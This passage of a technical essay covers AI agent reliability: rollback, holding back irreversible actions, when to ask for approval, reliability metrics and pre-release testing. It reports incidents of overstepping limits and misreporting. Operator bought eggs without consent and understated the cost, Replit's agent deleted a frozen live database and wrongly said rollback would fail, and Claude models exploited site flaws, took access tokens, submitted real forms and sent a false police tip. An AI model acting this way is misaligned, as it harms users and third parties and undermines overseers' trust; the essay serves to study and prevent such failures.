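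Other services need their own compensating actions. An earlier system, SagaLLM, uses a language model to find them, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may make them up. An agent could then book a hotel, planning to cancel online if the flight booking fails, and discover only after the failure that the hotel has no online cancellation. Having an engineer write and test the cancellation before the agent is allowed to book anything is safer. Few systems do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

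### Holding the action back

When no action can undo an email, the program can delay sending it. Atomix does this in four steps:

1. The agent calls its email tool as usual.
2. Atomix stores the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. The agent finishes the other steps, such as the reservations, which take effect at once because it needs the real confirmations.
4. If everything succeeded, Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same records to finish and then sends the email. If a step failed, it deletes the email and cancels the reservations.

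To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a job that involved an email and called it off in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and the choice of another branch. None of the emails should have gone out:

| Protection | Unwanted emails sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

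All the methods also delivered every email that should have gone out. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero but needed more code for each tool. Zero in 500 is good evidence that holding an email back works when the label is right, though the last row shows that the right label matters as much as the method of holding emails back.

Delaying irreversible actions has limits too. While a payment is still in a queue, the agent can't find out whether the airline will accept the card. And if a plan contains two irreversible purchases, the program has to release one before the other, so it may buy a non-refundable flight and then find that the non-refundable hotel has sold out. Only the airline and the hotel can prevent this, by letting the agent reserve both before it confirms either. In the original flight example, the $20 hold is a reservation of this kind for a single seat.

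An assistant can also request a dry run before committing to an action. The service checks the request and reports what it would do, as a checkout page does when it shows the final price. The result can become outdated, though, for example if another customer takes the seat before the assistant books it.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back every outside action until the end of a task and then checks the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares to post the summary in the team's chat. Each step is ordinary, but together they could reveal the key. In 45 risky tasks like this, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. It took a median of about 4 milliseconds to roll back local changes. Cordon's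 designers adapted the rival methods themselves, so the gap may be smaller against the originals.

### When to act, ask or stop

Earlier, the assistant had to decide whether to ask if the customer still wanted to travel. It can also make mistakes of its own, such as choosing the wrong date. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss that would remain after undoing everything possible. Then:

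expected loss = *p* × *L*

Suppose an assistant is about to buy a $900 non-refundable ticket and has a 3% chance of booking the wrong one. The expected loss from buying without asking is 0.03 × 900 = $27, so the assistant should ask the customer first if the expected loss from asking is smaller. Suppose she usually answers within ten minutes, the fare has a 5% chance of rising by $200 in that time, and the interruption is as bad for her as losing $5. The expected loss from asking is then 0.05 × 200 + 5 = $15, so the assistant should ask. If the chance of a fare rise were 15%, the expected loss from asking would be $35, and the assistant should buy at once. If the airline refunded all but $100 of a wrong booking, the expected loss from buying without asking would fall to $3, and the assistant could buy first and tell her afterwards.

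This assumes that the customer would catch every mistake. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the benefit of asking is *p* × *L* × *d*. If *d* is 50%, asking prevents an average loss of $13.50, which is less than the $15 cost of asking. In that case, the company should first try to make the request clearer, because buying without asking would still lose $27 on average.

The rule needs a more accurate estimate of *p* than most agents can give. If asking costs $15, the break-even point is 15/900, or about 1.7%, so the assistant has to tell a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated their success by more than 30 percentage points. A company would get a better estimate from its records of similar bookings, but it needs many of them. After a hundred bookings without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that the error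 rate is below about 3%.

Averaging also treats a rare, large loss the same as a more frequent, smaller one. A 0.1% chance of losing $27,000 has the same expected loss as a 3% chance of losing $900, but few customers would accept the first risk without being asked. The company should therefore set a limit on the possible loss, above which the assistant always needs approval, regardless of the expected value. A user's prohibition should also override the calculation. If a user asked the assistant only to compare fares, it shouldn't buy a ticket even if the expected benefit looks high.

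The assistant should stop if it can't tell whether an action is reversible, or if the page differs in an important way from what it predicted. It should also stop if it needs approval and gets no answer, even if that means letting a hold expire and losing $20. It can reduce the damage from stopping by doing read-only steps first, then reversible ones, and irreversible ones last. When booking a whole trip, for example, it should check that a hotel is available before buying the flight.

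### Why people approve bad actions

If an assistant asks for approval before every booking and 3% of the bookings are wrong, then on average 97 of every 100 requests are for correct bookings. A user who has approved dozens of good bookings may well stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Asking less often about reversible actions should help. Grouping several actions into one request also reduces interruptions, but users can more easily miss one bad item among nine good ones.

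Agents commonly ask a person to approve one tool call at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that such a request rarely contains enough information for a good decision, because the risk may come from earlier steps. In their example, a person who approves a chat message may not know that the summary in it came from a log containing a secret key.

If a planner asks only "Buy this seat for $400?", the customer can't tell that it also considered a $20 hold, so she will probably compare buying with not flying. A better request would show the full price, whether she can cancel and until when, the best alternative, and what the assistant will do if she doesn't reply. The planner already has most of this information from scoring the options.

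Approval should also apply only to what the customer saw. If she approves a $400 ticket and the fare rises to $520 before the assistant pays, the assistant should ask her again. Cordon checks the user's current wishes, the agent's permissions and the applicable rules just before it commits, because any of them may have changed since the task began.

### Operator's eggs

In early 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He reported that Operator needed his logins for grocery services, which gave it access to his saved cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while he was away from his computer. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68.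 The AI Incident Database records the case, *Incident 1028*, as a purchase without consent because Fowler had asked only for a price comparison.

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. After the purchase, OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask. OpenAI did not give a cause, and there is no evidence that Operator was running a tree search.

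OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for approval at critical points, so the model that misjudged the task also had to recognise that the purchase needed approval. A check outside the model would not depend on that judgement, but it is hard to build for a web browser. Atomix can hold back an email because the agent calls a tool that sends email. A browser agent only clicks a button, and with a saved card, one click may place an order, so an outside check has to work out which clicks place orders. It should also read the price from the checkout page, since an approval request based on Operator's own total would have understated the cost by almost $12.

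OpenAI said in 2025 that it was making the confirmation rules stricter and improving how the agent recognised unclear cases. Its Dots now have approval settings that users control. Meta's Muse is checked by an outside agent, the Sentinel, which can presumably make mistakes too.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from ordinary-language instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

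The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had announced a feature for returning to earlier versions of a project. Users who have just lost data need a way to see what they can restore without relying on the agent that deleted it.

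SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's own company, explains that Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live customer data. The agent could therefore change the live data, and the freeze evidently didn't block its commands. It is much less clear why the agent ran the deletion. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after queries returned nothing, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying out branches of a search tree. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation.

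Within days, Masad announced separate databases for testing and live data, better rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most important change, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying instructions. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data but can't modify it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of the live system, and waits for approval. The documentation also warns that some older apps may still use one database for both testing and live data.

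Rollback also has gaps that users may not expect. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that going back to an earlier version leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. That option restores only the test database, and the user has to restore live data separately. Users can also lose data by not approving a change. If the agent renames a column in the test database, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename when they publish, and deletes that column's data from the live database if they don't confirm it.

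## Measuring reliability apart from average success

According to OpenAI, Operator only occasionally failed to ask for approval, and an agent that fails occasionally can still have a high average success rate. Suppose the flight assistant handles 90% of cancelled flights correctly. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right and an almost 100% chance (1 − 0.1⁸) of getting at least one of the eight right. A company could truthfully advertise any of these three figures for the same assistant.

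### At least once, or every time

Researchers write the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed as pass^k. Pass@k comes from tests of code writing, where a program's own tests can pick out the attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service. If an agent attempts each task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are:

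- pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For a task with nine successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%, and pass@2 is 100%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always handles 90 out of 100 kinds of request correctly and always fails on the other ten has a pass^8 of 90%, and the company can send those ten kinds to its staff. An agent with a 90% chance of handling each request correctly has a pass^8 of 43%, and the company can't choose which kinds to send to staff because all are equally likely to fail.

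For a customer who makes a request once, the relevant measure is the average success rate, which is the same as pass^1. If she gives the assistant the same job every week for eight weeks, she needs pass^8 to be high, and so does a company that receives the same request from eight customers. A high pass@k helps her only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones leave no charges or messages behind. Recognising the successful attempt is hard. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), pass@k rose clearly with more attempts, but most methods of choosing among them gained little. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which lets an agent retry once and keeps the better attempt, also found that the remaining room for improvement was in choosing between attempts.

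In τ-bench, a user simulator plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has told the customer everything she needed to know. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others only some of the time. An agent that returns an item without the customer's confirmation can still pass, because the final database is the same either way.

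Newer agents also complete many tasks on some attempts but not others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, but succeeded every time on only about 36%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

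An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual cases change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent through 32 test cases five times. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether success repeats. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) adds other properties that engineers demand of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and proposes twelve measures that run from 0 to 1.

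**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For success and failure, the measure is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a success-or-failure result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0.64 at *p* = 0.9, and 0 at *p* = 0.5. It is also 0.64 at *p* = 0.1 and 1 for an agent that always fails, so it can be interpreted only alongside the success rate. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36.

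Two further measures compare the mix and the order of the agent's actions across runs. Suppose the flight assistant searches, places the hold, asks and buys in one run, and searches, asks, places the hold and buys in the next. It uses each type of action equally often in both runs, so it scores 1 for the mix. Turning one sequence of four steps into the other takes two edits, so it scores 0.5 for the order. The order matters because if the assistant asks before placing the hold, somebody else could take the seat while it waits for an answer.

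The last consistency measure covers cost, time and other resources:

resource consistency = e^(−average of standard deviation / mean)

If a job costs 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score for cost alone is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

**Robustness** is whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter:

robustness = success rate with the change / normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1

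Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its original success rate. The changes include tool faults, altered data formats and field names, and reworded requests. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, the same as one that falls from 20% to 18%.

**Predictability** is whether an agent's confidence tells users when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. They then calculate three scores:

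- Calibration groups tasks by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the size of each group.
- Discrimination is the share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.
- The Brier score, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

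An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose two agents each get 70% of bookings right. One reports 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are no help in finding the bad bookings. The other reports 95% whenever it succeeds and 90% whenever it fails. It is badly overconfident, but a company could catch every mistake by checking the bookings rated 90%.

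The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and the study uses it alone to represent predictability in its overall score. The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.79 and the other gets about 0.76, so the agent that gives no warning scores higher. A company that wants people to check doubtful cases should look at discrimination directly. It also needs the agent's confidence before an irreversible action, but the study collects it afterwards, which is soon enough to review a draft but too late to stop the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

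**Safety** in this study means how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm could follow:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Low, medium and high severity are scored as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a minor slip in 4% of tasks.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging hides rare disasters, and they treat it as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. For example, if the agent that deletes records scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its overall score from 0.8 to about 0.85.

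### What the Princeton study found

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, so that variation came from sources other than random sampling, such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also ran the tasks with faults in 20% of tool calls, with changed data formats, and with five rewordings of each request, including typos and abbreviations.

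Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The individual measures changed unevenly:

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Low for success and failure in all models. Agents repeated the types of action better than their order, and their use of resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. |
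| Robustness | Near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the request still hurt many models. |
| Predictability | Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
| Safety | The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation, and severe violations were rare. |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

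Predictability has improved, but the models remained overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, handing over the tasks with the lowest confidence would have worked no better than choosing tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Faulty tasks can also distort this measure. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension, because an agent that is confident and right is scored as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

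The small overall gain partly reflects how the score works. Outcome consistency can fall when an agent starts to solve tasks that it used to fail every time. Most models were already close to the maximum scores for handling tool faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. These three measures make up a third of the overall score. The gap between pass@k and pass^k also shows that agents often fail at tasks they can solve, so that finding does not depend on the overall score.

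The fault test may have been too easy. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the program around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that the agent has to handle. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with an airline's website going down.

The results have other limits. The study used two sets of tasks and only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, for each set. Another scaffold could give the same model a different reliability profile. GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models tested, judged the rule violations. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher temperature. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes a success rate by almost four percentage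 points.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of Operator's unconfirmed purchase and Replit's deletion of a database. For example, a rule check would look for purchases made without confirmation, and rewording a ban on changes would test whether the agent still obeyed it. Early warning is plausible for frequent failures but less so for rare ones. An agent that skips confirmation in one purchase out of 200 would have about a 52% chance of completing 130 test purchases without a violation.

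Reliability needs its own measures because two agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. An agent that always succeeded would be consistent, but no current agent does so on realistic tasks. One reasonable objection to measuring consistency is that variation is sometimes useful. A user who asks for gift ideas twice probably doesn't want the same list, and a planner should change its path when the last seat is sold. The study therefore lets companies leave out the measures of how closely an agent repeats its actions.

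### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Removing random sampling, an obvious possible cause of inconsistency between runs, does not reliably fix the problem. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models on OSWorld at temperature zero, with the computing set up to avoid variation between batches. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Making each model follow one fixed plan in every run didn't consistently help either. Small differences on the screen can still change the course of a run. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

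Unclear instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote each task so that it stated what the test would count as success, then measured pass^3 again. Next, they wrote plans based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs, and refined those plans once:

| Model | Original instructions | Clear instructions | Clear, with a plan from earlier runs | Clear, with the refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
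| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the tasks helped all three models, which supports asking customers to clarify ambiguous requests before planning. The gains are probably larger than a real assistant would get, because the rewritten tasks drew on the test's checking program. Plans from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude, even though the researchers knew for certain which runs had succeeded, whereas a company would often have to guess.

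### What search does to consistency

Search could make an agent more consistent by averaging out occasional mistakes. Mistakes compound over steps, as prediction errors do, so an agent with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without one. If the agent takes three independent samples at each step and follows the majority, its error rate per step falls to 2.8%, and its chance of completing all ten without a mistake rises to 75%.

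Voting can't correct a misunderstanding that most samples share. Suppose an agent gets a yes-or-no question right 30% of the time. A majority vote of five independent answers lowers its accuracy to 16% but raises its outcome consistency from 0.16 to 0.45, because the agent now gives the same wrong answer more often.

Voting has helped in some tests and hurt in others. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) ran agents four times on questions about documents and took the most common answer. This helped the weaker agents most, since the stronger ones already gave more consistent answers. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a web agent choose every action by a vote among samples. On WebArena-Lite, ten samples per step raised its success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% but used almost ten times the tokens, and twenty samples brought no further gain. On the longer tasks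 of Online-Mind2Web, twenty samples lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that different wordings of the same action split the vote. These are average success rates, so they don't measure how often the agent would succeed on every run of the same task.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Tool-Bench*, come closer to a direct measurement for tree search. Their agents solve data-science problems from the competition site Kaggle by calling a long series of tools. The researchers ran each agent repeatedly and reported how often it completed a valid series. They call this share "consistency", but it is a success rate. Their results for six competitions with GPT-4.1-mini make it possible to calculate the other measures, taking ten runs per competition:

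| Agent | Average share of valid runs | Pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 35% | 4% | 0.17 |
| LATS, with the model scoring each state | 33% | 4% | 0.23 |
| Tree search, rewarded only for a final product | 17% | 3% | 0.61 |
| Tree search, rewarded for each completed stage | 70% | 45% | 0.43 |
| Tree search, one stage at a time | 65% | 27% | 0.17 |

Search with the model as scorer was no more reliable than acting without search, and Chittepu and colleagues found that LATS cost about ten times as much as the reactive agent. The two agents with checks on each stage did much better. For example, a program gave credit for cleaning the data only after confirming that no values were missing. The outcome consistency column also shows that this measure is misleading on its own. The worst agent has the highest score because it failed so regularly, and the agent that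 searched one stage at a time scores the same as the reactive agent despite completing almost twice as many runs.

These figures come from six competitions and an old, small model. They also don't isolate the effect of the tree search, because no reactive agent received the same checks and feedback on each stage. In a separate comparison, a simple agent that wrote code and corrected it after errors beat all the tree searches in both valid runs and quality of results. A company should therefore try adding checks to a simple agent before it adds a search.

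Inconsistent scores probably contributed to LATS's poor results. Chittepu and colleagues report that as the history grew longer, the model scored states erratically and the search began to favour failed branches. *GATS* (2026) replaced the model's ratings and proposals with a systematic search over a fixed world model, and succeeded 8 to 13 percentage points more often than LATS with the same search budget. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 command-line tasks on which an agent had both succeeded and failed. A model's scores for successful and failed runs of the same task typically differed by only about 0.05. When gaps are that small, slight noise in the scores can change which option ranks highest, so a planner may choose differently from run to run even if it considers the same options.

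*Diffusion Language Model Inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) found that search generally made results less variable on question-answering and coding tests. Those tests don't involve websites that change between runs or purchases that might need to be undone, so the finding may not apply to agents.

### Cost, warning signs and what nobody has measured

Search can raise costs while making them more consistent relative to their average. Suppose one attempt costs 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. Five independent attempts then cost 50 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 cents. The resource consistency score for cost rises from 0.61 to 0.80, although the average job costs five times as much. As with outcome consistency, the score is useful only alongside the average.

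A search that stops when it finds a good plan may have the opposite effect. It might examine two states in one run and twenty in the next, depending on which branch it tries first. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) notes that earlier search methods generally can't penalise expensive actions or adapt as their budget runs out. Waiting times can become less regular even when the number of samples is fixed, because the planner has to wait for the slowest sample. If 5% of model calls are unusually slow, a planner that makes five at once will wait for a slow call 23% of the time. None of these studies measured how much a search agent's cost or delay varies when it repeats the same task.

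Comparing options can also produce a warning that a reactive agent doesn't have. Lee and colleagues measured how far the sampled actions agreed at each step. One of their measures is the margin:

margin = share of samples for the commonest action − share for the next commonest

If nine of ten samples place the hold and one buys the seat, the margin is 0.8. If four place the hold, three buy and three ask the customer, it is 0.1. Failed runs had lower margins on average, and the difference grew in later steps. The researchers used the margin to decide when a second call to the model should choose among the candidates. When the samples largely agreed, the agent followed the majority, because the extra call sometimes overruled a correct choice. This method worked better than voting at every step and used fewer tokens.

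The margin is available before the agent acts, unlike the confidence that Rabanser and colleagues collected. So the flight assistant could ask the customer whenever its samples disagree about a non-refundable purchase. But a difference between average margins doesn't establish how many individual failures this warning would catch, and samples that share a misunderstanding will agree.

Nobody has measured what search does to calibration in the Princeton study's sense. A planner's highest score tends to be too high, so using it as a confidence figure could make the agent seem overconfident. The effects on robustness and safety are also unmeasured, since none of the agents in that study used an outside search. A planner might get around a broken tool by taking another branch, or go wrong because its world model is based on an outdated version of a page. If it tries branches on live websites,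 it also takes more actions per job, which gives it more chances to make mistakes such as charging the wrong amount.

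## Testing before release to customers

Published studies of other agents can't establish how reliable a particular assistant will be, so a company that sells one has to run its own tests. It can test each part alone, then test the whole assistant on copies of real services, and then release it to customers in stages. Testing the parts first takes few resources and helps engineers find what to fix.

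### Testing each part alone

The engineers can begin with a few hundred saved situations, such as cancelled flights with different fares and customers. Experienced staff list the actions they would accept in each one. The engineers measure how often the model's list of options includes at least one of these actions. They should draw as many samples as the product will, because a rare option such as the hold is more likely to appear in a larger sample. They can also use the model's lists to measure how often a forbidden plan, such as charging the customer's employer, gets past the safety filter.

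To test an assistant's predictions, engineers need a copy of the service on which they can carry out every option, because ordinary business records contain only the results of actions that somebody chose. If staff have always bought the ticket, the records can't show what would have happened if they had placed a hold instead. Engineers should compare predicted and actual results on specific facts, such as the final price and how long a hold lasts, because a prediction can describe a page well and still get the price wrong. If the assistant predicts three steps ahead, the test should chain three predictions.

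The copy also provides the true results needed to test the scorer. Most of the comparisons should be between options that the planner ranks near the top, since a scorer that is accurate on ordinary pairs can still mislead the planner on close calls, as Bakshi and Bose's did. A useful measure is:

value lost = true value of the best option on the list − true value of the option chosen

This counts a $200 mistake as a hundred times worse than a $2 one, whereas a count of wrongly ordered pairs treats them alike.

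Faults in different parts also interact. Suppose the flight customer has only a 50% chance of still wanting to travel, the world model estimates 80%, and the hold is missing from the list of actions. The assistant buys the seat, which is worth $100 on average. If the engineers correct only the prediction, the assistant asks the customer first, which is worth $180. If they add only the hold, the assistant places it, which is worth $280, because the hold ranks highest even with the wrong prediction. The engineers can measure these effects by correcting one part at a time and rerunning the same cases.

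### Testing the whole assistant at the budget on sale

Testers should give the finished assistant the same number of options, planning horizon and time limit that it will have with customers. Lower limits are also worth testing because the assistant may have to cut its search short when the servers are busy. Tests with higher limits show whether results are still improving or whether extra options have begun to make them worse.

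The planner also needs a reactive rival that costs the same. The rival can spend the money on a stronger model, longer reasoning or an extra check before it pays. These invented results show why the comparison matters:

| Version | Cost per job | Jobs done correctly | Wrong purchases per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 5 cents | 80% | 6 |
| Reactive, stronger model | 20 cents | 85% | 4 |
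| Planner, 4 options per step | 20 cents | 86% | 3 |
| Planner, 16 options per step | 80 cents | 88% | 7 |

The planner with four options scores six points higher than the cheaper reactive version, but only one point higher than a reactive version that costs as much to run. With 16 options instead of four, the planner does more jobs correctly but also makes more than twice as many wrong purchases. If a company tested the planner with 16 options and sold it with four, the published results would not describe the product its customers receive.

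Confirming a small difference between two versions takes many jobs. With 1,000 jobs per version, chance alone can easily move the gap between two success rates near 85% by three points in either direction. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 9,500 jobs per version, or fewer if both versions do the same jobs.

### Where to run the tests

A fixed list of questions and expected answers is of little use for testing a conversation, because each step depends on the reply before it. In *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, Stiefel and the researcher Zhou Yu discuss testing instead with simulated customers who have different personalities, goals and unusual requests. In *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, Yu (2026) describes adding these tests to the automatic checks that developers run before deployment. Yu is linked to Arklex AI, a vendor, so she has a commercial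 interest in the method.

Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, so a company should include some who change their minds, give up, reply after the hold has expired, or lie. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes Claudius, an agent that ran vending machines in Anthropic's offices. One employee tricked it out of $200 by claiming it had promised a discount. Such tricks were common at first, and Claudius lost quite a bit of money. The damage stayed small because the customers were staff and people reviewed the agent's purchase requests.

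The assistant's test account should copy a real one, but with invented personal data and a payment system that moves no money. It should also change as a real account does, with other travellers buying seats, holds expiring and confirmations arriving late.

Engineers should then introduce faults on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests with adjustable settings that let engineers make a tool fail, rename a field or reorder a reply, then run the same task again. The most expensive fault for the flight assistant may be one in which the payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. If this happens in 1% of purchases, and the assistant pays again without checking in half of those cases, one customer in 200 gets two tickets. A test in which the payment fails would not reveal this problem.

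A web page or an email may contain hostile text that looks like an instruction to the assistant, such as a request to forward the customer's details. This text can affect the options a planner considers, the outcomes it predicts or the scores it assigns, so the engineers should compare the assistant's actions with and without it. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so a high robustness score on their measures is not evidence that an assistant can resist such attacks.

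The answer key needs testing too. Almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks turned out to be faulty. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect assistant scores 95%, and an assistant that makes the same mistakes as the key scores higher. Faulty tasks also affect training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a spring review flagged more than 10% of the environments in the company's training mix for problems including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A sensible precaution is to have a person recheck every task on which several versions of the assistant agree with each other but not with the key.

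### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Testing on real websites avoids the work of copying them but can do harm. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' sites during evaluations and internal use. The report groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits in a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

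Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to get data that normally requires a fee. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

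Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. It was producing examples of how to use randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Haiku sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic notified the police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks. The police called the delay unacceptable.

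Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. In its tests, the new safeguards blocked every reported case. This is weaker evidence that they would block new kinds of cases, since the engineers presumably knew about the reported cases when they built the safeguards.

These cases have several implications for testing an assistant that acts:

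- A practice copy must have no route to the real site. If the copy fails, the test should end.
- Engineers should check the isolation before each test. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which still applies if the isolation fails.
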